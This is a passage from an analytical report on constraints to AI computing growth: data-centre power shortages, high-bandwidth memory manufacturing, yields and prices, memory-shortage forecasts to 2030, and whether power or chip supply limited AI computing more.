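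A battery is less useful if the shortage lasts for days. In a long winter storm, demand may stay too high for the battery to recharge, and the operator must then start generators or stop some computing. The cuts in the Duke study are short on average, but planners have to prepare for the longest one. A site with both a battery and a gas plant can handle short and long shortages, and may burn gas for fewer hours than a site that relies on turbines alone.

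### How much of the shortage could disappear by 2030?

In 2025, the IEA estimated that grid constraints could delay about 20% of the data-centre capacity planned worldwide by 2030. Norris and colleagues cite forecasts that American data centres will add up to 65 GW through 2029. If the 20% estimate also applies to the United States, up to about 13 GW would be delayed.

The IEA expects onsite power to cover 6% to 13% of American data-centre growth to 2030, or 4 to 8 GW on this forecast. If utilities also signed non-firm agreements for a tenth of the 76 GW in the Duke study, about 8 GW, the total would be 12 to 16 GW, enough to remove nearly all of the shortage.

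The 20% estimate is probably too low now, because it predates most of the growth in the Texas queue and the recent shortfall in PJM. If 40% of the planned capacity (26 GW) were late, the same measures would remove roughly half of the shortage. Removing the rest would require non-firm agreements for another 10 to 14 GW, or a similar amount from better use of existing lines. Both are technically plausible, but reconductoring projects would have to start by about 2027 to help before 2030, and utilities would need to trust data centres to cut their load on request.

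These routes will probably help less outside the United States. Developers elsewhere had announced or begun only about 13 GW of onsite gas capacity by April 2026, and high gas prices make onsite generation from gas unattractive in Europe. European data centres will have to rely mainly on non-firm connections, batteries and improvements to existing lines.

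## Why is it hard to make more high-bandwidth memory?

Making a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes about as much factory capacity as making three gigabytes of the ordinary DRAM in computers and phones, and the ratio rises with each generation of HBM, according to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025). The three companies that make nearly all HBM need several years to build a new factory.

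### Why AI chips need HBM

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, the processor has to read the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. It also reads the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for the text so far. With a single user, the processor uses each weight only once per token, as *TileLens* (2026) explains, so it spends most of its time waiting for data. The maximum speed therefore depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver per second:

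tokens per second = bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 GB of HBM, with a published bandwidth of 8 terabytes (TB) per second. Suppose it runs a model with 200 billion weights of one byte each, and each user's KV cache takes 1 GB. For a single user, the chip reads 201 GB per token. This takes at least 25 milliseconds, so the user gets at most 40 tokens per second.

A standard 64 GB server memory module has a bandwidth of 51 GB per second, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026). Four of these modules could hold the same model, but they would take about a second to deliver the data for each token.

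A chip that serves many users at once can read the model's weights once per step for all of them, but it has to read a separate KV cache for each user.

| Users served together | Data read per step (GB) | Time per step (ms) | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| 32 | 232 | 29 | 34 | 1,100 |
| 88 | 288 | 36 | 28 | 2,400 |

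With 88 users, the chip produces about 60 times as much text as with one, and each user's answer arrives only 30% more slowly. But 88 users fill the memory. If the conversations were longer and each cache took up 4 GB, only 22 users would fit. AI companies therefore need HBM for its capacity as well as its speed.

Real systems are slower than the formula suggests. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) tested models with 7 to 8 billion weights, serving one user at a time. Nvidia's H100 reached 19% to 31% of its theoretical speed, while the L4, a cheaper chip with much slower memory, reached 35% to 81%. Delays other than reading from memory evidently matter more when the memory is fast and the model is small. They should matter less for large models with many users, where each step reads far more data.

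Many leading models are also too big for one chip. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick takes up 746 GB, according to *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (2026), so it needs at least three B300s to hold it. Models of this type read only some of their weights for each token, but all the weights have to be in memory.

Chip designers have responded by adding more HBM to each chip. According to Epoch AI, the H100 has 80 GB, the H200 has 141 GB, the B200 has 192 GB and the B300 has 288 GB. Nvidia would need 3.6 times as much HBM to make the same number of B300s as H100s.

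### From silicon wafer to finished AI chip

HBM starts out like any other DRAM, on a silicon wafer 300 mm across. In a clean room, a factory hall with almost no dust, machines build hundreds of memory chips, called dies, on each wafer. They print circuit patterns with light (lithography), etch away some material, add more, and repeat these steps for months.

For HBM, the maker also etches thousands of tiny holes into each die and fills them with copper. These wires, called through-silicon vias, carry data and power up and down the stack. They take up space that could otherwise hold memory.

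Machines then grind down the back of the wafer. A new wafer is about 775 micrometres thick, and a finished HBM4 stack, with 16 memory dies and another die underneath, can be only about that thick. This leaves less than 50 micrometres for each layer, thinner than most human hairs. Silicon this thin bends and cracks easily.

The maker tests the dies, cuts them apart and stacks the good ones 8, 12 or 16 high. The base die at the bottom passes data between the stack and the processor. In HBM4 this die contains more advanced circuits than before. Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron's diverging approach to HBM4 base dies* that Micron makes its own, SK Hynix has TSMC make it, and Samsung uses its own contract chipmaking business.

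After another round of tests, the stacks go to a packaging plant, usually TSMC's, where machines mount them beside the processor on a base with extremely fine wiring. Each HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, compared with 64 for an ordinary memory module, and a normal circuit board has no room for so many. HBM is fast mainly because it has so many connections. If each one carries 8 gigabits (1 gigabyte) per second, a stack delivers about 2,000 GB per second.

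*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that limited packaging capacity and the shortage of HBM have repeatedly held back chip production.

### How small losses multiply

One bad layer can ruin a whole stack. If each layer has a 99% chance of working and failures are independent, the chance that every layer in a 12-layer stack works is 0.99^12, or about 89%.

| Success rate per layer | 8-high stack | 12-high stack | 16-high stack |
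|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |

A failed 12-high stack usually wastes 11 good dies. If each layer has a 99% yield, the maker uses an average of 13.5 dies for each good 12-high stack and 18.8 for each good 16-high stack. The taller stack therefore needs 39% more dies to provide a third more memory.

This calculation leaves out the spare connections that makers build in, which rescue some faulty stacks. It also leaves out the effect of the thinner dies that taller stacks need, which may lower the success rate per layer.

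Packaging causes more losses. Epoch AI assumes that the established version of TSMC's CoWoS process succeeds 95% to 99% of the time, and that the newer version for Nvidia's Blackwell chips does slightly worse. When packaging fails, the manufacturer has to throw away both the HBM and the processor, so it is important to test the stacks beforehand. If 1% of stacks had a fault that the tests missed, about 8% of chips with eight stacks would contain at least one bad stack.

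These difficulties have made HBM more expensive. Ma and Patterson of Google found that its price per gigabyte rose 35% between 2023 and 2025. The price of DDR4, an older type of ordinary DRAM, fell 46% between 2022 and 2025. All memory prices then jumped in 2026, but Ma and Patterson expect the two trends to diverge again in the long run.

### Why more HBM means less memory for phones and PCs

By most estimates, HBM needs three to four times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM. TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026) gives roughly that ratio relative to DDR5, the current standard for PCs and servers. A June note from S&P Global (2026) gives more than three times, but that figure comes from Micron, so it does not independently confirm Micron's own ratio.

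Stacking losses explain only a small part of why HBM needs three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. At a 99% yield per layer, they raise the number of dies needed for a 12-high stack by 13%. Other causes must therefore account for a factor of about 2.7. The vertical wires and the wide interface make each die larger, and some dies fail before stacking.

Suppose a factory processes 100 wafers a week and gets one unit of ordinary DRAM from each. If it switches ten wafers to HBM, which needs three wafers per unit, it makes 90 units of ordinary DRAM and 3.3 units of HBM. Its total output falls by almost 7%, although it still processes 100 wafers.

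At the same three-to-one ratio, the 288 GB of HBM in a B300 displaces 864 GB of ordinary memory, enough for 72 high-end phones with 12 GB each. A 1 GW data centre with 460,000 of these chips would displace the memory for about 33 million phones, or 44 million at a ratio of four to one.

Memory makers decide how to divide their wafers between HBM and ordinary DRAM partly on price. HBM has to sell for about three times as much per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM to bring in the same revenue per wafer. If phone and PC makers bid up the price of ordinary DRAM, AI companies have to pay more for HBM too, or memory makers have less reason to produce it.

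The shift also affects storage. In June 2026 Micron told investors that memory companies were converting clean rooms from making flash memory, which stores files in phones and data centres, to making DRAM.

### Why the three makers can't expand quickly

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce about 95% of the world's DRAM, according to Fortune (2026). Their quickest way to make more memory is to fit more of it onto each wafer, but progress has slowed. Ma and Patterson note that the capacity of a DRAM die used to quadruple every three to six years. Quadrupling the 8-gigabit capacity of 2014 will take more than ten years.

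The makers therefore need more wafers, which requires more clean rooms. A new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and takes several years to bring into operation, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS. Micron cites long construction times, a shortage of skilled workers, permits and the need for more energy infrastructure as obstacles to expansion. Data centres face some of the same obstacles.

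Once the building is ready, the maker has to equip it. The most advanced DRAM processes use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Micron has signed a multi-year agreement with ASML to secure machines for its next generations of DRAM.

Memory makers have also been wary of building too much, because earlier booms ended in a glut. To reduce this risk, Micron had signed 16 long-term contracts by June 2026. Contracts with automotive customers generally last three years, and the others typically run from 2026 to the end of 2030. Customers must pay for what they ordered even if they no longer want it, and have promised $22 billion in deposits and other financial commitments. The contracts cover about 20% of Micron's DRAM volume over the period, so most of its output is still exposed to a fall in demand.

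### When the new factories open

The table shows Micron's main projects and two packaging plants planned by its competitors. The packaging dates come from Voltgrid News' *Half of Six AI Packaging Plants Target 2029* (2026), and the rest from Micron.

| Plant | Product | First output | Date of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron, Singapore | HBM packaging | Early 2027 | November 2026 |
| Micron, Idaho, first factory | DRAM wafers | Mid-2027 | June 2026 |
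| Micron, Tongluo, Taiwan | DRAM, in an existing building | Mid-2027 | June 2026 |
| Micron, Idaho, second factory | DRAM wafers | Late 2028 | June 2026 |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | HBM packaging | Second half of 2029 | November 2026 |
| Samsung | HBM packaging | 2029 | November 2026 |
| Micron, New York | DRAM wafers | 2030 or later | December 2025 |

The largest expansions are in South Korea. As of January 2026, SK Hynix planned to open the first clean room at its huge new Yongin site in February 2027. Samsung said in November 2025 that its fifth factory at Pyeongtaek would start running in 2028. SK Hynix has since brought the whole Yongin timetable forward by 12 years, but warned that even this would not meet the demand it expects (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). In August it committed another $38.1 billion to factories at Yongin and Cheongju (Lilly, 2026,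 *SK Hynix Bets $38B On New Fabs*).

A new factory produces little at first because engineers install the machines in stages and spend months reducing defects. The memory chips must then be stacked and packaged to make HBM. Wafers from Idaho in mid-2027 will therefore add little to the supply of AI chips that year. Micron expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 and 2028, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026).

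New plants can also open late. SK Hynix's Indiana plant is a year behind its earlier schedule, and the company has raised its estimated cost from $3.87 billion to over $4 billion. Adding machines to an existing plant is faster, and SK Hynix was doing this in June 2026 at its packaging site in Cheongju to prepare for mass production of HBM4 (Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix readies HBM4 packaging push as Nvidia demand grows*).

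### Customer approval and the change to HBM4

A maker can't sell a new type of HBM in volume until its customers have approved it. Nvidia and other chip designers test the stacks with their own processors, checking speed, heat and reliability. Samsung announced a 12-layer version of HBM3E in February 2024, but it did not pass Nvidia's tests until September 2025, according to press reports. Until then, Samsung could not supply that version to Nvidia, the largest buyer, even though it had factories and a product.

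The process starts again with each generation. HBM4 has twice as many data connections as HBM3E and allows stacks of up to 64 GB, compared with 36 GB for a 12-high HBM3E stack. Micron began shipping it for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in March 2026, according to S&P Global. SK Hynix reportedly started mass shipments to Nvidia at the end of June (Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp*).

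By October, the three companies were at different stages of the move from HBM3E to HBM4, according to *HBM3E vs HBM4*, an explainer for investors (Sean, 2026). HBM4 made up about 60% of Samsung's HBM sales. SK Hynix expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in the fourth quarter. HBM3E still accounted for most of Micron's shipments in its 2026 financial year.

A new generation of high-bandwidth memory can temporarily reduce the number of usable stacks, because defects are more common at first. Micron has reported that its output of 12-high HBM4 is growing twice as fast as its output of 12-high HBM3E did. But better yields can't fully make up for a lack of wafers, especially since each gigabyte of HBM4 needs more wafer area than before. Sean concludes that the limit is still the number of good stacks, which depends on wafers, clean-room space and yield.

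HBM4 may also make supply less flexible. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes plans for base dies designed for particular customers. A maker could not easily sell a stack built on one of these dies to someone else if the customer cancelled.

### Chinese makers and export controls

The United States restricted exports of HBM to China in December 2024. Epoch AI finds that this sharply reduced Chinese consumption and left more of the world's supply for American chip designers. The controls changed who received HBM but did not increase production.

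China is trying to make its own HBM. CXMT, its largest DRAM maker, has been developing HBM3, which is two generations behind HBM4, and cannot buy ASML's EUV machines. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) argues that gaps in American export policy are helping China catch up. For now, Chinese companies will probably ease the shortage more by making ordinary DRAM than by making HBM. If more phones and PCs used Chinese memory, the three leading makers could devote more wafers to HBM with less of a shortage in those markets.

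### Could AI chips use less HBM?

Software can reduce the need for HBM. If the weights in the earlier example took up half a byte each instead of a full byte, the model would shrink from 200 GB to 100 GB. A single user could get almost 80 tokens per second, and the chip would have room for 188 users' caches instead of 88. But storing weights less precisely can make a model's answers worse, and companies may use the freed memory to run larger models.

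HBM is hard to replace. Two American companies, Cerebras and Groq, built AI chips that relied on SRAM, a very fast memory inside the processor itself. Language models soon became too large to fit in SRAM, and Ma and Patterson report that both companies had to add external DRAM.

High-bandwidth flash, a newer proposal, is flash memory stacked in the same way as HBM. Ma and Patterson estimate that one stack could hold 512 GB, over ten times as much as a 48 GB HBM4 stack, and deliver data at about the same rate. But flash takes much longer to respond to each request, can use up to twice as much power, and wears out if the chip writes to it too often. It would suit a model's weights, which do not change while the model answers questions, but not the KV cache, which grows with every token. In the example, five flash stacks could supply the weights at the B300's full speed, and the chip would need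 only 88 GB of HBM for its 88 users.

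## How severe is the memory shortage, and will it last through 2027?

On 28 October 2026, SK Hynix told investors that its customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as it could supply. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, reports that the company's third-quarter operating profit reached 80% of revenue and that it expects memory to stay scarce through 2030. SK Hynix earns more when buyers expect a long shortage, so its forecast needs checking against other evidence.

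### What the IEA said, and where it got its evidence

In April 2026, the IEA wrote that a shortage of HBM had developed since about October 2025 and "is anticipated to persist through at least the end of 2027". In its full report, the IEA was slightly more cautious, writing that the shortage "could last at least until late 2027".

The IEA follows the memory market because it forecasts data centres' electricity use from server shipments, but it relied on the technology industry for nearly all its evidence. It took the 2027 date from a 2025 publication by IDC, a market research firm, so its statement adds little independent support to IDC's. Micron supplied the three-to-one wafer ratio for HBM. The research firm SemiAnalysis supplied the figures for memory in the leading AI systems, which had less than 150 GB in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 GB by 2027.

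The IEA estimates that a new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation, so a company that started one when the shortage appeared in late 2025 could not produce much before late 2027. Even then, the new factories may not add enough supply to end the shortage.

Analysts cited in the full IEA report estimate that memory supply allows at most around 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, roughly what the agency's central forecast assumes. On that estimate, there is enough HBM for the growth the IEA expects but not for the much faster growth AI companies want.

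### How much HBM do the largest buyers take?

The best public estimates of who uses HBM come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). They cover Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, four American chip designers that together took nearly all the world's HBM in the second half of 2025.

The companies do not publish how much HBM they buy, so Epoch AI estimated it. It first estimated how many AI chips each company sold, mostly by dividing revenue by likely prices, and added the chips and parts that Nvidia and AMD held in stock. It then multiplied the number of chips by the amount of HBM in each and by the price of HBM. For the world's supply, it used Micron's estimates of the HBM market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. HBM has to arrive about eight weeks before a finished chip ships, so Epoch AI moved the supply period earlier to match, which gave $31.6 billion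 for the chips sold in 2025. It repeated the calculation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs. In the median result, the four designers took over 90% of the year's supply.

The four companies spent about $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. If that share averaged 55% in 2024, the companies spent about $12 billion on HBM that year and $32 billion in 2025.

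These numbers are rough estimates. If every component's cost were at the unfavourable end of its range, memory's share could have been anywhere from 42% to 62% in early 2024 and from 54% to 73% in late 2025. Spending of $32 billion would also slightly exceed the whole adjusted supply of $31.6 billion, so at least one of the estimates must be off, and "nearly all" is about as precise as the data allow.

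The largest designers' high share of HBM does not prove that it is scarce, either, because almost all HBM goes into AI chips and they would take most of it even during a glut. Their share also rose because American export controls shut out Chinese buyers. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024. By Micron's figures, the world market averaged $1.5 billion a month that year. Chinese companies were probably stocking up before the controls took effect, after which the American designers could buy much of the HBM that Chinese companies no longer could.

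### Prices, profits and "sold out" factories

Prices and stocks are better evidence of scarcity. The IEA found that memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. Stocks fell from almost four months' worth in late 2024 to around three weeks' worth in late 2025, which leaves buyers little time to look elsewhere if a delivery fails.

The memory makers' results show how much they earn from higher prices. Samsung's figures come from Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026) and SK Hynix's from Nam.

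| Third quarter of 2026 | Samsung's chip division | SK Hynix |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue (trillion won) | 147.1 | 104.6 |
| Operating profit (trillion won) | 106.5 | 83.3 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 72% | 80% |

Memory brought in 140.7 trillion won of Samsung's chip revenue, according to *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* (권, 2026). Together, the two companies sold about $184 billion of memory in three months. CSIS puts worldwide memory sales for all of 2024 at $165 billion.

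Most of that growth came from higher prices. SK Hynix's revenue rose 328% in a year and its operating profit 632%. Its costs therefore rose 63%, from about 13 trillion won a year earlier to 21 trillion in the latest quarter. If the cost of making a gigabyte stayed the same, output also rose 63%, and the average price must have risen to about 2.6 times its earlier level. Better production methods may have lowered the cost per gigabyte, in which case output grew more and prices less, though no memory maker could have quadrupled its output in a year.

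The makers also say they have sold their future output, but they use "sold out" loosely. SK Hynix told investors that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029, although its long-term contracts with 14 large customers cover just over half its capacity for 2027 and 2028. According to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026), the company reached that conclusion by adding demand it was still discussing with customers. Those customers have specific purchase plans but have not yet signed for all of the output.

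The claim is better supported for HBM in 2027. Both Korean companies have finished negotiating their 2027 HBM volumes and prices. 권 reports that Samsung has sold all of its 2027 HBM at its target prices and that customers keep asking for more.

### HBM and ordinary memory are scarce in different ways

The supply of HBM is growing fast, but not as fast as demand. Micron estimates that the market nearly doubled in value between 2024 and 2025. According to Ma and Patterson, the price per gigabyte rose only 35% between 2023 and 2025, so most of the growth must have come from higher output.

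Ordinary DRAM is scarce partly because makers have moved wafers to HBM, and its prices have risen far more than HBM prices. The tenfold price increase reported by the IEA covers memory in general. Since HBM prices rose only moderately up to 2025, ordinary memory must account for most of that increase.

AI also increases demand for ordinary memory. The servers that hold AI chips also contain standard DRAM and flash storage, and SK Hynix's sales of both grew in the third quarter. CSIS cites a projection that data centres will use roughly 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. Phone makers therefore compete with AI companies for the same DRAM chips.

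The two markets affect each other because makers choose which kind of memory to produce. Suppose that a gigabyte of HBM sells for four times as much as one of ordinary DRAM. At the three-to-one wafer ratio, a wafer of HBM brings in a third more than a wafer of ordinary DRAM. If the price of ordinary DRAM then doubles while a yearly contract holds the price of HBM steady, the HBM wafer brings in a third less. The maker would do better to switch some wafers back to ordinary DRAM, or to demand a much higher price for HBM in the next contract.

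### Has the shortage reduced the number of AI chips?

The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has probably kept AI chip production lower than it would otherwise have been. Production still grew quickly, and nobody publishes how many chips designers would have ordered with unlimited memory. But the IEA calls HBM a binding constraint on AI server production from the second half of 2025, and the behaviour of chip designers supports this.

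AI chip designers were already taking nearly all HBM, so any more had to come from new production. They could have obtained more processors by outbidding phone and PC companies, since they used only about 11% of the world's most advanced processor wafers in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. Some customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and lithography machines, which suggests they could not simply buy the memory elsewhere.

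Chip designers have also begun to put less memory beside each processor. SK Hynix confirmed in October that some customers were moving from stacks of 12 memory dies to stacks of eight. The company explained that these customers wanted to build more AI chips from a limited supply of HBM (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*). Press reports named Nvidia as one of these customers and said that it had also lowered its speed requirement for HBM4. The lower requirement should let more finished stacks pass Nvidia's tests.

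Suppose a designer has 960 good memory dies and makes a chip with eight stacks. If each stack has 12 dies, a chip needs 96, so the supply is enough for ten chips. Reducing each stack to eight dies lowers the need to 64 per chip, so the same supply is enough for 15. Shorter stacks also waste fewer dies in production.

But each chip then has less memory. With 3 GB dies, capacity falls from 288 GB to 192 GB, too little for a model with 200 GB of weights. Newer dies that hold 4 GB each would recover much of the loss, giving the eight-high version 256 GB. This is consistent with SK Hynix's argument that larger dies in the next generation, HBM4E, will offset much of the reduction.

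The number of chips is therefore an incomplete measure of the shortage. An AI company may receive all the processors it planned for but serve fewer users with each one, or need more of them to hold the same model.

### Who goes without memory?

AI companies can pay far more for memory than most other buyers. In the earlier examples, a 1 GW site had $30 billion of servers and about 460,000 AI chips, or about $65,000 of equipment per chip. If memory prices rise by $10 per gigabyte, the 288 GB of HBM in each chip costs $2,880 more, which adds about 4% to that figure. The same rise adds $120 to the cost of making an $800 phone with 12 GB, or 15% of its price, and $40 to the cost of making a $150 phone with 4 GB, or 27%.

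Makers of cheap phones and PCs therefore have the hardest choice. They can raise prices and lose customers, fit less memory, or stop selling some models. Large phone companies often buy under contracts, so they may pay less than the highest market prices and face the increase later than small manufacturers that buy from month to month without that protection.

The shortage affects industries well beyond consumer electronics. CSIS reports that in June 2026, American trade associations for carmakers, medical device manufacturers, telecommunications companies, retailers and others asked the Trump administration to act on it. These groups want cheaper memory, so they have a reason to describe the problem in strong terms. Their complaint is still credible, because a car or a medical scanner may need only a few dollars' worth of memory but cannot ship without it.

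OpenAI reportedly reached agreements in 2025 for up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month for its Stargate data centres. CSIS puts that at roughly 40% of the world's output. OpenAI may never take the full amount, but any capacity that memory makers reserve for it is unavailable to other buyers.

### Forecasts from 2027 to 2030

The published forecasts agree that the shortage will last through most or all of 2027. They differ on what happens afterwards.

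| Forecast by | Date of forecast | Covers | How long supply stays short |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, cited by the IEA | 2025 | Memory for AI | At least until late 2027 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | HBM | Through 2027 |
| CSIS | 2026 | All memory | Through at least 2027 |
| Samsung | October 2026 | All memory | Still tight in 2028 |
| SK Hynix | October 2026 | All memory | Through 2030 |

The five forecasts share much of their evidence, so they are less convincing than five independent forecasts would be. The IEA repeats IDC's date, and CSIS relies on industry forecasts. Samsung told investors that its view of 2028 drew on the opinions of several market research firms, and such firms get much of their information from memory makers and their customers.

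The later dates for the end of the shortage come from memory makers such as Samsung and SK Hynix, which have the most to gain from such forecasts. A customer who expects scarcity until 2030 is more willing to sign a five-year contract, pay a deposit and accept a high price. Forecasts of a long shortage also support the makers' share prices. Because the makers know their own construction schedules and order books better than anyone else, their forecasts are still useful, but they should carry less weight because of that interest.

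The companies' spending is more informative. SK Hynix plans to invest significantly more in 2027 than in 2026, which suggests it expects strong demand for several years. But it is also protecting itself against a glut. 권 and 박 report that it is building the shells of new factories early, opening the clean rooms in stages and installing machines in line with demand. If orders weaken, the company can leave part of a building empty.

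Samsung expects little relief in 2028 because factories take so long to build and equip that money spent in 2027 will add little output the following year. HBM4E and HBM5, the generations after HBM4, will also have larger dies and need more processing steps, so each wafer will yield less memory. The argument about 2027 spending is sound, but it leaves out factories that companies are already building. Samsung planned to invest 76.8 trillion won (about $57 billion) in its chip business in 2026. SK Hynix's new site at Yongin and Micron's first Idaho factory should start producing in 2027, with larger volumes in 2028.

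The war in the Middle East could delay some of that output. Chip factories use helium to cool their equipment, and factories in South Korea and Taiwan bought more than half of their helium from the Gulf. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until attacks damaged its plants. In April, the IEA reported that chipmakers were coping with the help of stockpiles and other suppliers. A long interruption in helium supplies would reduce memory output even if every factory opened on time.

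### How could the shortage end early?

Some of the demand may not be real, because buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to order more than they need. Suppose a chip designer needs 100 units of HBM and expects each of the three makers to fill half of any order. It orders 200 in total and receives the 100 it needs. Each maker can then truthfully say that orders are twice its supply, although the designer has no shortage. Developers inflate the queues for grid connections in much the same way.

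Inflated orders probably explain only part of SK Hynix's figure. Its long-term contracts require deposits, and a customer has to test each maker's HBM before using it, so duplicate orders cost money and take work. Designers who were only pretending to be short of HBM would also have no reason to remove a third of the dies from each stack. Their doing so shows that HBM is scarce, but not that demand is really double the supply.

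Past booms are a stronger reason to doubt the 2030 forecasts. Memory makers tend to expand when prices are high, and their new factories often open after demand has slowed. A factory costs a lot to build but relatively little to run, so its owner keeps producing even when prices fall sharply. World memory sales rose almost 79% in 2024, by CSIS's figures, partly because the industry was recovering from a glut in 2023.

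The makers argue that contracts have changed this pattern. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business*, agrees, but only "for now". SK Hynix's contracts usually last five years and keep prices within an agreed range. They protect the company if a rich customer wants to cancel, but less so if an AI company runs out of money, or if many customers ask to renegotiate at once and SK Hynix wants to keep their business. Investors seem to have some doubts too. SK Hynix stopped considering a stock market listing for Solidigm, its American flash memory business, partly because chip companies' share prices had fallen.

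Designs that need less memory per chip will not necessarily reduce total demand. According to 董, SK Hynix expects customers who use shorter stacks to buy the same total capacity and spread it over more AI chips. As long as AI companies can use every chip they get, they can use the memory they save to build more chips. The savings would shorten the shortage only once something else, such as power or money, limited the number of chips.

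How long the shortage lasts depends mainly on the size of the real gap and the growth of demand. If demand at the start of 2027 is *r* times supply, and supply and demand grow by *s* and *d* a year, supply catches up after *t* years, where

*t* = ln(*r*) ÷ ln((1 + *s*) ÷ (1 + *d*))

The table assumes that supply grows by 25% a year. SK Hynix expects DRAM demand to grow by a mid-20s percentage in 2027, and buyers cannot use much more than the makers produce.

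| Demand at the start of 2027 | Demand falls 20% a year | Demand stays level | Demand grows 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% above supply | March 2027 | June 2027 | September 2027 |
| 30% above supply | August 2027 | March 2028 | January 2029 |
| Twice supply | July 2028 | February 2030 | June 2032 |

If demand grows by 25% a year or more, supply never catches up. The calculation holds prices constant, but in practice higher prices would drive away some buyers and close part of the gap. It also treats all memory as one product. Even so, it shows why a modest amount of double ordering matters so much. If demand stays level, supply takes almost two years longer to close a gap of 100% than a gap of 30%.

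SK Hynix's assumptions are far more optimistic than any column in the table. It expects the large cloud companies to raise their capital spending by more than 60% in 2027 and to more than double the power capacity they have secured. If grid connections are delayed, some of that demand for memory will be delayed too, giving new memory factories more time to catch up.

The HBM shortage will very probably last through 2027. Samsung and SK Hynix have already sold next year's output, and little production from new factories can reach AI chips before the end of that year. Ordinary DRAM is also likely to stay expensive that long, but its price could fall sooner if data-centre spending were suddenly cut, which would free server memory for phones and PCs within months. Forecasts for 2028 and later are much less certain because they depend on AI companies continuing to increase their spending after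 the new factories open.

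## Has power or chip supply held AI computing back more so far?

Since 2024, chip supply has probably held back the world's AI computing more than power has. Chip designers used nearly all the packaging capacity, and then nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, while developers who were short of power could sometimes pay more to get it another way. But power was the tighter limit for some companies, including Microsoft in late 2025. The question is hard to settle because companies mostly keep private how many chips they can't power and how much powered data-centre space they have no chips for.

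### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence would be a count of unused chips and empty data halls. Chips sitting in a warehouse with nowhere to plug them in would show that power or buildings were the limit, while finished halls with electricity but no servers would point to chips. Companies rarely publish either number, so outsiders also have to look at prices, waiting times and what buyers pay to get ahead of others.

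| Evidence | Can outsiders see it? | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chips without power | Only if a company admits it | Some chips are always on their way into service |
| Powered halls without chips | Partly, from satellite images and grid data | The hall may be filling up, or may lack customers |
| Price premiums | Yes, for memory, turbines and rented chips | The rent for an installed chip also pays for its power |
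| Waiting times | Yes | A buyer who ordered early may lose nothing |
| Payments to skip a queue | Sometimes | They show what one rich buyer will pay, not how much is missing |

Idle chips don't always indicate a power shortage, because it takes time to ship, install and test a chip even when the power is ready. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study of a Chinese site, assumes that four months pass between a chip's sale and its use. If chipmakers deliver 30 GW of chips a year, a four-month lag means that 10 GW of them are waiting at any moment. An executive could truthfully describe part of that as chips without power. A lag that grew to six months would raise the amount waiting to 15 GW and would be better evidence of a shortage.

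Unused power is just as ambiguous as evidence. In June 2026, large electricity users in Texas had permission to draw 8.9 GW but were using 4 GW. Some of that gap belongs to cryptocurrency mines and to sites that are still filling up, so it does not measure a lack of chips.

A long wait for power or chips reduces AI computing only if the buyer started too late and has no other source. Judged by waiting times alone, power seems to be the main limit. Grid connections can take five to ten years in many places, according to the IEA, compared with about two years to bring a new chip factory into operation. But a developer can build a gas plant while it waits for the grid, whereas a chip designer can't make its own HBM.

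### How the bottleneck moved between 2024 and 2026

Advanced packaging was the main bottleneck in chip production from late 2024 to early 2025, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC expanded CoWoS capacity almost fivefold in two years, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 35,000–40,000 a year later and 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. The four designers' share of the output has since fallen to 80–85%, which leaves some room for other customers.

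HBM became a tighter limit than packaging during 2025. Epoch AI dates the change to the first quarter, when the four designers' share of the world's HBM jumped. The IEA describes packaging as a constraint in 2025 and memory as a binding one from the second half of the year.

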